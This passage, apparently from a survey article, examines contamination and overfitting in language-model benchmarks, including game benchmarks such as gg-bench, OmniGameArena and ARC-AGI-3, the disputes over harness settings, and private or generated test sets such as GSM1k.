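The first measure identifies models that keep walking into walls. The second, step efficiency, is harder to trust. One published table gives GPT-4o-mini a score of 0.975 in Invest, a game it never won, even though the formula requires at least one win. Win rates are therefore the safest measure to rely on.

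GPT-4o-mini, a small model, won about 10% of its plays across 118 games and had no wins on 477 of the 540 levels. By 2026, Li and colleagues had also compared nine models on six games, with 25 plays per game. The table gives the win rates of five of them and of two planning programs from the original contest:

| Player | Aliens | Boulderdash | Escape | Sokoban, generated levels | Sokoban, human-designed levels | Zelda |
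|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 80% | 0% | 44% | 52% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 0% | 36% | 28% | 4% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 0% | 96% | 68% | 4% | 76% |
| DeepSeek R3.2 | 28% | 0% | 60% | 56% | 24% | 64% |
| OLETS | 100% | 56% | 68% | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 100% | 28% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 24% |

Gemini 3 Flash beat OLETS, the winner of the first planning contest, in Escape and on the generated Sokoban levels, and tied with it in Zelda. OLETS had an exact forward model and 40 milliseconds per move, while Gemini had the rules in English but no simulator and no comparably strict time limit.

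The two sets of Sokoban levels follow the same rules. The human-designed levels come from a well-known public collection, so contamination would have helped the models on them, yet every model that won any Sokoban levels did worse on this set. These levels need longer plans, which evidently mattered more than any familiarity. All nine models failed at Boulderdash. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of a fundamental difficulty, but if the Boulderdash prompts resembled the sample prompt, the advice to avoid gems may have contributed.

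Li and colleagues also gave six of the models a record of earlier steps and found no statistically significant effect. But they tested each level separately, with five plays under each condition, so even a change from no wins to five could fall short of significance. Over the five levels of Aliens together, Llama 3.2 90B rose from 0 wins in 25 plays to 13 with the record. If the plays were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about three times in 100,000. In Sokoban, o3-mini fell from 13 wins to four. The harness, the software that gives a model its memory, tools and instructions during a test, can therefore change the results considerably.

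Li and colleagues put "infinite games" in their paper's title because anyone can write or generate more games in VGDL. They did not test this, but used the contest's existing library and left having language models write new games to future work. There is some reason for doubt, since earlier attempts to generate VGDL games randomly produced mostly unusable ones.

### Checking what a model already knows

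Researchers can also question a model about a game before it plays. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of 34 browser adventure games, asked two models about particular situations in a sample of its games. GPT-4o's answers to three of ten questions showed prior knowledge or invented details, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers showed neither.

Knowing the games did not help GPT-4o much. In one case it described what to do but did not do it when playing. With the same harness, it reached 4.6% of the story milestones on average, compared with 6.6% for Claude. Ten questions are too few to rule out that a model knows the games. A model that knew the answers to a quarter of all such questions would have about a 6% chance of knowing none of the ten.

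Replacing names can reveal prior knowledge that affects a model's score. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on six popular games, including Ace Attorney, a detective game in which the player exposes contradictions in court. Models did better at Ace Attorney when their output was closer to a transcript of the game. This correlation fell when the researchers replaced the names, rewrote the background story and prompted the models to reason. Correct answers will resemble the transcript anyway, so the correlation alone would not have shown memorisation, but its fall after these changes makes memorisation a more likely explanation.

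### New games and secret old ones

Keeping the choice of game secret gives little protection against contamination if the game is famous. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) uses ten popular games from the 1990s and keeps three secret. This makes it harder for developers to build a harness for each game, but the secret games may still be in a model's training data. Contamination cannot have raised the published scores by much, because the best models completed only 0.48% of the benchmark.

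Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *OmniGameArena*, built twelve new games in Unreal Engine 5, a widely used commercial game engine. Before releasing them, they searched the web for the games' names, task phrases, rules and scoring events, so that they could exclude anything already public. They then showed a model screenshots from these games and from three older benchmarks, and asked it to name each game and describe how it works:

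| Benchmark | Games | Named | Mechanics described |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALROG | 6 | 67% | 100% |
| lmgame-Bench | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Orak | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| OmniGameArena | 12 | 0% | 50% |

The zero is reassuring but not surprising, since no training data could contain the name of an unreleased game. Lin and colleagues treat the 50% as a sign of leaked rules, but a model can often work out what to do from a picture of a track with obstacles and a finish line. Showing the same screenshots to people who had never seen the games would have given an idea of how much anyone can guess from them.

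The games were hard for the models of early 2026. GPT-5.5 came first in four of the seven single-player games, but on average it got only 47% of the way through a two-dimensional obstacle course. In the two cooperative two-player games, no model scored more than 37% of the maximum.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether what models learned about a game carried over to altered versions. In each of ten rounds, a model played five times, studied its record, and wrote itself short instructions for the next five plays. A second model rejected instructions that relied on memorising the map. The researchers then tested the best round's instructions on three versions of the game that the model had not used when writing them.

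In Last Stand, the player has to survive on a platform whose tiles fall away one at a time. One version used a new seed, another dropped connected tiles together, and in the third the falling tiles followed the player. The table shows how much the instructions changed the share of the time limit that each model survived, in percentage points:

| Model | Original game | New seed | Tiles fall in clusters | Tiles follow the player |
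|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +64 | +28 | −17 | +1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +62 | −10 | −27 | −4 |
| GPT-5.5 | +54 | +29 | +42 | +1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +70 | +27 | −6 | +2 |

The gains on the original game are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of ten rounds. Judging by how much scores varied between plays, this may have added 10 or 20 points, so most of the improvement is real. But three of the four models had learned to find a safe tile and stay on it, which works only while tiles fall one at a time. GPT-5.5 had learned to move briefly and then look again, and it gained least on the original game but most when tiles fell in clusters.

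A model can therefore overfit to a game without any change to its weights, through the instructions it writes for itself. The new seed tested only an unseen level, and three of the four models still improved there. Only the changed rules showed how narrow most of the instructions were. In Shared Floor, a cooperative game about delivering orders, the instructions helped all four models on all three altered versions. Those versions only moved the workbenches and items, so advice such as watching what a teammate is carrying still applied.

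### Games written by a language model

People built the games in OmniGameArena, which makes them expensive to replace once they become known. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, had a language model write the games instead. Their benchmark, gg-bench, consists of two-player games in text form, which they produced as follows:

1. OpenAI's o1 model wrote 1,000 rulebooks and a program to run each game, at a cost of $1,162.
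2. Automatic checks removed games that crashed, ran too long or had too many possible moves.
3. For each remaining game, a small neural network learned by playing against itself for a million steps. The researchers saved it at four points in its training.
4. The four saved versions played each other, six times per pair. If one of them won more than 80% of its matches against another, the researchers kept the game and made the loser the language models' opponent.

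Only 126 games remained after filtering. The last step is a performance-profile filter like those earlier researchers used on arcade games, and it also uses too few plays. In a game of pure luck without draws, one of the two players will win at least five of six matches 22% of the time. With six pairs of players, the chance that this happens in at least one pair is about 77% if their results are independent. The filter therefore shows that the opponents are beatable, but not that skill decides the game.

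The language models' low win rates suggest that few of the games were pure luck. Each model played every game 30 times against the chosen opponent, a trained agent that also used tree search. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models that answered without extended reasoning won between 7% and 10% of their plays. Three reasoning models won much more often, with 31% for o3-mini, 33% for DeepSeek R1 and 36% for o1. These scores are from May 2025, and newer models have overtaken all seven.

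Verma and colleagues looked for near-duplicates with a plagiarism detector for students' code, which scores the similarity of two programs from 0 to 1. The median similarity between each game and its closest match in the set was 0.41, compared with 0.72 for known examples of plagiarism. This is reasonable evidence that o1 did not write the same game over and over. It doesn't show that the games are new, because the researchers compared them only with each other. The detector could also miss duplicates, since two programs for the same game can look quite different.

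Some of the games resemble games and puzzles that were probably in the models' training data. In one that o1 named Isolation, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, never next to a claimed square, and a player who cannot move loses. The first player can always win by taking the middle square and then mirroring the opponent's every move. Mirroring is a standard trick in mathematical puzzle books, and mathematicians have long studied this game as Dawson's chess. In another game, players take digits from either end of a row, much like a well-known programming exercise about coins. The rulebooks are new, but a model trained on the older games could apply what it learned from them.

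The filters may have made this worse. Number games rose from 20% of the original 1,000 to 37% of the final set, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%, probably because their rules are harder to program correctly. When Verma and colleagues repeated the process using the weaker GPT-4o to generate the games, only ten of 1,000 passed the filters, and eight of those were nearly identical to tic-tac-toe.

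Chen, Zhang and Zhai (2026) make this objection more generally in *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial*, arguing that even when test items are new, a model can have already absorbed the usual ways of solving items of that type. This is domain-specific overfitting, in the terms of the older contests. Verma and colleagues have released their code, so a developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. A new set from the same process would then contain games the model had not seen, but of a kind it had trained on.

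However, o1 lost nearly two thirds of its plays of the games it wrote, so knowing a game's ingredients was not enough to play it well. It also had no clear advantage on these games, since its lead over DeepSeek R1 was within the margin of error. Verma and colleagues expect stronger models to write harder and more varied games, and the difference between o1's games and GPT-4o's supports this, though it compares only two models.

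The gg-bench paper leaves it to future work to measure how original the games are and whether models do better on the less original ones. A simple study could ask people who know many games to name the existing game most similar to each of the 126. If models won much more often at games that closely resemble existing ones, gg-bench would be measuring prior knowledge as well as the ability to handle new games.

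## ARC-AGI-3: private games for frontier models

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games for testing AI models, and its makers keep 110 of them secret. The games have no instructions, so a model has to play to find out what its actions do and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded in 2024, released the benchmark in March 2026. The leading models scored under 1% at first. By September one of them scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

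### From puzzles to games

Each puzzle in the earlier versions, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and official scores come from private puzzles, so memorising the public ones shouldn't help.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles rose slowly, from about 20% for the winner of a 2020 contest to 53.5% for the best entry in 2024. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose much faster. ARC Prize (2025) gives 37.6% as the best verified score of a commercial model at the end of 2025, and ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026.

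In the paper that introduces the games, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation says it believes that frontier models overfitted to both sets of puzzles, "either incidentally or intentionally". A company could do this without ever seeing a private puzzle:

1. Ask a model to write more puzzles like the public ones.
2. Have the model solve them, and check the answers automatically.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
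4. Repeat, if necessary until the model has practised on millions of puzzles.

The private puzzles were similar in kind to the public ones, so a collection that large would contain puzzles very similar to many of the private ones. Similarly, in CoinRun, the better network did almost as well on new levels as on old ones after training on 8,000 levels. Keeping the test puzzles secret does not prevent this kind of domain-specific overfitting. Some contest entrants used the method openly. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the team that won that year's ARC-AGI-2 contest, with 24.03%, relied heavily on synthetic data.

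The foundation's evidence about frontier models comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In the official test, a puzzle is a grid of numbers, and the prompt mentions neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns them. This is unlikely to be a lucky guess, because other common numberings differ. In computer terminals, for example, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. The model had almost certainly trained on ARC-AGI material and recognised it from the format alone.

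That is contamination, but it is weak evidence that Google mass-produced puzzles. The public puzzles had been online for six years, along with entrants' programs and many articles, and a model could have learned the colours from those. A more direct test would be to renumber the colours in the same puzzles and see whether a model's score fell.

Whatever the cause, the foundation concluded that private test items should from now on be out-of-distribution from anything public.

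### Choosing the games

In ARC-AGI-3, the model sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. It has up to seven actions: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing happens between its turns, so quick reactions don't matter. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is a tutorial. The format is close to what Genesereth and Björnsson called "really general game playing", except that the model gets no running score and learns only which level it has reached.

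| Set | Games | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Showing people what the games are like |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing companies' models on their own servers |
| Fully private | 55 | Ranking entries in the ARC Prize competition |

ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one. The foundation also made the public games a poor guide to the private ones, which have a wider range of mechanics and little overlap with the public set. General Video Game AI had hidden its test games too, but its organisers mostly adapted arcade classics. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 had to avoid resemblance to existing games. They could not use letters, numbers, pictures of real objects such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". The games' titles are also secret because a title might reveal the aim, so the public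 sees only a four-character code.

To check that two games differ enough, the designers ask whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If each game takes a 400-line program, a joint program of 400 lines or fewer means the games are too alike.

This is a lenient test. Two games whose 400-line solutions shared 300 lines would still count as distinct, because the joint program would have 500 lines. If the separate solutions are as short as possible, the joint program can't be shorter than the longer one, because it solves that game too. Only games with practically the same solution would then fail. The test can catch near-copies, like the hidden level that made the DQN look better than it was in 2018, but not more loosely related games.

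The foundation also screens out games that can be won by luck. A program that acts at random must fail to beat any level after the tutorial in a million steps. The foundation estimates the chance of a random win by mapping the positions a player can reach and the moves between them, and it accepts a level only if that chance is no more than 1 in 10,000. Tutorial levels can be easier, and a random player has a 1 in 355 chance of beating the first level of the public game ls20.

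This filter keeps games that every current program loses, whereas the performance profiles of Nielsen and colleagues remove them. People check those games. Ten members of the public try each game, and at least two must finish every level the first time they see it. 486 people tested 414 candidate games and earned $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they solved.

The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that some people solved each one, which doesn't imply that a typical person can. If only one person in ten could finish a game, there would still be a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers would finish it, so a game that hard could easily pass the screening. Many of the games were easier, with six or more successful testers.

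### Working out a score

Scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people. For each level, the baseline h is the median number of actions among the testers who finished it. If an even number finished, h is the higher of the two middle counts. A model that finishes the level in a actions gets a level score of (h/a)², capped at 1.15. An unfinished level scores zero. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and the benchmark score is the plain average over all games.

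Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each, as in this example:

| Level | Weight | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | 7 |

The agent gets 7/15, or about 47%. A separate rule caps a game's score at the weighted share of levels finished, here 10/15, or 67%. An agent therefore can't make up for a missing level by being very fast on the others.

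The paper is inconsistent about the 1.15 maximum. Its formula applies the limit to h/a before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.15² ≈ 1.32, but its text gives 115% as the maximum level score, as does ARC Prize's current documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. An agent that takes nine actions on each of the first four levels and 20 on the last gets 85% under the documented rule and 91% under the formula.

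Very low scores are hard to interpret because of the squaring. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any level it finishes earns at least (1/5)² = 4% of full credit. In five-level games, a benchmark score of 0.5% could mean that a model matched people on the first level of one game in 13 and finished nothing else, or that it finished two levels in more than half the games, as slowly as the rules allow.

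The original, stricter baseline was the second-best tester's result on each level, and the maximum level score was 1. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important, because one unlucky early choice could dominate a person's score. Testers who easily beat the baseline on most levels could also score below 100% because of one slow level. In April, ARC Prize switched the baseline to the median and raised the maximum level score to 1.15.

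Models did fail at games that untrained people could finish. On a web forum, momom2 therefore goes too far in comparing the claim of 100% for humans and under 1% for AI to p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. But 100% is the human score only by definition, and the median leaves out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. By that estimate, a model scoring 50% would play about as well as an ordinary member of the public.

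### Three practice games and 22 new ones

The foundation wants to keep two kinds of overfitting off its official leaderboard. It defines task-specific overfitting as building or training an agent with knowledge of the public games and then testing it on those games. To show how easy this is, the foundation published a harness that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves, much like the script that replayed button presses in Sonic. The official leaderboard therefore never shows public-set scores.

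Domain-specific overfitting means preparing an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. A developer could train it on thousands of generated games similar to these or write suitable strategies into the harness. In April, the foundation therefore announced that official tests would use no harness. Every model would get the same short prompt, telling it that it was playing a game and should try to win. The foundation would supply no tools.

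In an experiment that supported this decision, the foundation hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses with access to only three public games, then ran the harnesses on the full public set. In a variant of one unseen game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another unseen game, it scored 0% either way.

The paper argues convincingly that models can read the grids and use the controls well enough, since otherwise no harness could have helped so much. It also concludes that success with a harness on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The evidence for this is mixed, because the game where the score rose from 0% to 97.1% was unfamiliar to the harness's developers.

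The Duke team's overall score makes the second conclusion look even weaker. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results, lists the team's harness at 50.2% on the public set. Even if the harness scored 100% on all three practice games, it averaged (25 × 50.2 − 300) / 22, or about 43%, on the other 22. If this is the same version as in the experiment, the harness worked on many new games and failed on others. The private games are more varied than the public ones, so it might have done worse on them.

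### From 0.5% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest official score, 0.50%. In May, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July.

Five days later, OpenAI objected to how the foundation had tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds at most 42 frames, fewer than the 50 or so actions people need for a single level of one public game.

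OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it also uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. Neither setting contains information about the games, but GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The new score can't be compared directly with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which came from the semi-private games, although some coverage suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was now ahead. Even before the settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones.

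Chollet largely accepted the objection. The Decoder quotes him as saying that general-purpose settings are acceptable if nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought it tolerable as long as the settings and costs were public.

Meanwhile, other developers were getting nearly perfect scores on the public set. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness that has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The model thus builds the forward model that General Video Game AI had supplied to its planning agents. Schema scored 99% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Two other harnesses on the community leaderboard also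 build models of the game in code: Tycho, which has 100%, and NVIDIA's NOOA, which has 85.1%.

These scores are self-reported, and anyone could study the 25 games beforehand. Schema also got a second attempt at any game where it scored below 80, with a stronger model or more reasoning, and the better result counted. If a harness succeeds in 70% of games on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, rerunning the failures once raises the success rate to 91%. The rule also requires knowing the score before deciding whether to try again, which an agent can't do in an ordinary test.

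In September, OpenAI's next model did equally well on games its developers had not seen. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on the semi-private set for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all companies and lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own tools for keeping reasoning and compacting the record.

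| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the Standard harness, Astra did much better when it reasoned more, probably because extra thought on each turn partly made up for the thoughts it had lost. With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% even with it set to none. Differences of a few points in the table may be luck, since ARC Prize's policy is to run each test only once.

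The Next Web also objects to the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Astra's score came from a test with the Provider Adapter and Sol's from a test without it. On the more comparable figures, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months. Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize announced that it would report both harnesses from then on, five months after its paper had ruled harnesses out of official scores.

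### The results of December

The foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives new scores for frontier models with the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter scores in this table also draw on ARC Prize's results page. That page doesn't name the harness behind Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was presumably the adapter, since the model scored far lower with the Standard harness.

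| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Programs entered in the competition itself had to run offline, without help from a company's servers, and the foundation scored them on the fully private games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. In a 2025 preview contest with three hidden games, it had come first with 12.58%, using a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen. By June 2026, according to ARC Prize (2026), it had switched to a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code.

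The fully private games had never gone to an AI company's servers, so leaked games are unlikely to explain the 72.56% result. Domain-specific overfitting could still have contributed, because entrants knew the format, had months to prepare for it, and were not bound by the official leaderboard's rules. The result is therefore better evidence of what a team can build for games of this type than of how well the underlying model handles something unfamiliar.

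In the parallel contest on ARC-AGI-2, Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on the private puzzles. The previous year's winner scored 24.03%. Faisal reports that three other teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

Skill at the puzzles had been a poor predictor of skill at the games, as these figures from ARC Prize's results page show:

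| Model | Listed in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 17 October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2% | 99.09% |

Models that had overfitted to the puzzles would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. The games also require exploration and a good memory of past moves, and the page mixes results from different harnesses.

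### Keeping the semi-private games private

To test a company's model, the foundation has to send the games to that company's servers, so it requires every company to sign a zero data retention agreement, a promise not to keep what the foundation sends. It also turns web search off so that a model can't leak a game in a search query. The foundation plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

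The retention rule may have delayed the testing of one prominent model. ARC Prize's results page lists Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with scores for both sets of puzzles but none for the games. In September, the programmer Simon Willison noted that no result had yet been published. If Anthropic would not or could not promise to delete the data, the rule would have prevented a test on the semi-private games. The puzzle scores don't quite fit this explanation, because the same rule covers the puzzles, though the foundation had less to lose with puzzles it had already sent to many companies. The page gives no reason for the missing score, and several other models lack one too. The public games need no such agreement, so Zeng and colleagues could use Fable 5 on them in July. By November, the model's successor, Fable 5.2, had an official score.

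Agreements can fail, so the foundation also watches the difference between a model's public and semi-private scores. Developers can train on the public games but not on the semi-private ones, so a shrinking difference may mean that the semi-private games have leaked. This check works only if the foundation knows how hard the two sets are, but its paper describes the public games as easier and its current policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set, which agrees with the paper. The scores would also fit the policy if the model was already somewhat familiar with the public games.

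The check becomes useless when models approach 100% on both sets, because the difference is then close to zero whether or not anything has leaked.

### Is the harness part of the ability?

The foundation originally argued that a harness brings human intelligence into the test. It compared models with people who had not seen the games before arriving at the testing centre, received no advice on strategy, and used no tools. If an engineer has told the model what to look for, the score partly reflects the engineer's intelligence. The paper also argues that a truly general system would not need this kind of help.

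But the comparison with a person can also be used to criticise the original test. People at the testing centre could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so removing a model's reasoning after every move gives it a handicap that none of them had. OpenAI adds that it trains its models with their reasoning kept and that customers use them that way, so a test without it measures a product that few people use.

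Chollet's condition, that nobody should have developed the settings for ARC-AGI-3, separates the easy cases fairly well. A harness with a list of likely game mechanics is clearly fitted to these games, while memory that helps with any long task is no more fitted to them than a person's memory is. Schema is harder to place because its developers built it for ARC-AGI-3, but its method of writing down a theory as a program and testing it could be useful in many fields. The paper predicts that companies will build the best general ideas from harnesses into their models, as they did with step-by-step reasoning, so an idea that first counted as outside help would later count as part of the model's ability.

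The stronger argument for a uniform harness is that it makes different companies' models easier to compare. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the Standard harness and trails it slightly with the adapters. With adapters, nobody can tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the models and how much from each company's memory software. But the Standard harness isn't neutral, since it favours models that are good at choosing which notes to keep. Publishing both scores is therefore more informative than publishing only one.

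Neither harness shows whether a company has trained its model on lookalike games. A comment in a forum thread with intenex quotes Chollet's February prediction that models would take about a year to master ARC-AGI-3, and that scores would "go up fast" if large companies targeted it directly. Scores did rise fast, but general progress could equally explain the rise. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol also beat a Pokémon game and a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training cutoff. These examples are encouraging, but OpenAI chose them.

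The private games are a better safeguard than the private puzzles were, because practising on copies of the public games should help less. A company could still have a model invent thousands of varied games with hidden rules and train on those. To find out how much such training matters, researchers could test the same models, with the same harnesses, on unpublished games from a different studio, as Justesen and colleagues did when they moved agents from generated levels to human-designed ones. The foundation has other plans for its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, which according to Faisal is due in early 2027 and will test whether models can come up with new ideas.

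## Private and generated tests of language models outside games

Most tests of language models are lists of questions or programming tasks, but their makers protect them with many of the methods that contest organisers used. However, outside evaluators can't retrain a frontier model from scratch, as the MineRL and Procgen organisers did with entrants' agents, so they have to use the other methods on models whose training data is usually secret.

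### New questions of the same kind

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By 2024 the best models answered more than 95% of its test questions correctly, but they could have memorized some of the answers. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote to resemble those in GSM8k.

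The comparison is only useful if the two sets are equally hard. The problem writers looked at three GSM8k problems at a time and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem where the answers differed. They also dropped problems until the answers in the two sets were similar in size. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

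Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. With sets of this size, the difference typically varies by less than two points by chance, so the largest drops are real. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8k problems also tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorisation. Yet Phi-2, a small model that lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems.

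Fresh items therefore detected contamination. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop, but they may still have seen GSM8k. Zhang and colleagues think that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and that the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for just one model.

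The newer *BEYONDBENCH* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lacks this careful matching. It reports that models with over 90% on fixed tests such as GSM8k get only about 50% on "equivalent" generated problems. But its chart uses the hardest part of the benchmark, which includes Sudoku and other logic puzzles. A model that has memorised nothing could still show this gap if it is better at school arithmetic than at Sudoku.

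### Near-copies in the training data

A private question can have a near-copy in the training data even if it never leaks, much as one hidden level in the 2018 learning track resembled a training level. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such copies in the training data of Olmo 3, which is public. They call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item, however different the wording. They searched as follows:

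1. They took all of the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the rest, about 260 GB of text.
2. They used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar lists.
3. For each test item and each of five datasets, they picked 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1% of texts.
4. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the ones it accepted.

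Every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. On 190 hand-labelled pairs, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. At that rate, nearly every item would have at least one false duplicate among 100 candidates. The second check must have removed most of these, since about a quarter of the CodeForces problems had no duplicates, but the 75.9% may still be somewhat too high. The MBPP figure is more reliable, because about 40% of the candidates for a typical exercise were duplicates. If 40% of the most similar 0.1% of texts are duplicates, about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate a given exercise.

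Developers try to filter test items out of training data, mostly by looking for shared strings of text. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters together and removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. The search also found about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, copied word for word in Olmo's training data. Olmo's developers have since fixed this.

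To measure how duplicates affect scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 further on copies or semantic duplicates of half of a benchmark, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The semantic duplicates in this experiment were artificial. The table shows results with regenerated stories for MuSR, which asks multi-step reasoning questions about stories, and with paraphrased puzzles for ZebraLogic.

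| Benchmark | Extra training | Practised half | Held-out half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
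| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

The MuSR result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a private set. Training on duplicates of 125 items raised the score on the other 125 by 20 points, and the generalisation gap between the halves was practically zero. An evaluator comparing public and private scores would therefore have seen nothing wrong. Training on texts that resembled MuSR items but weren't duplicates hardly changed the score.

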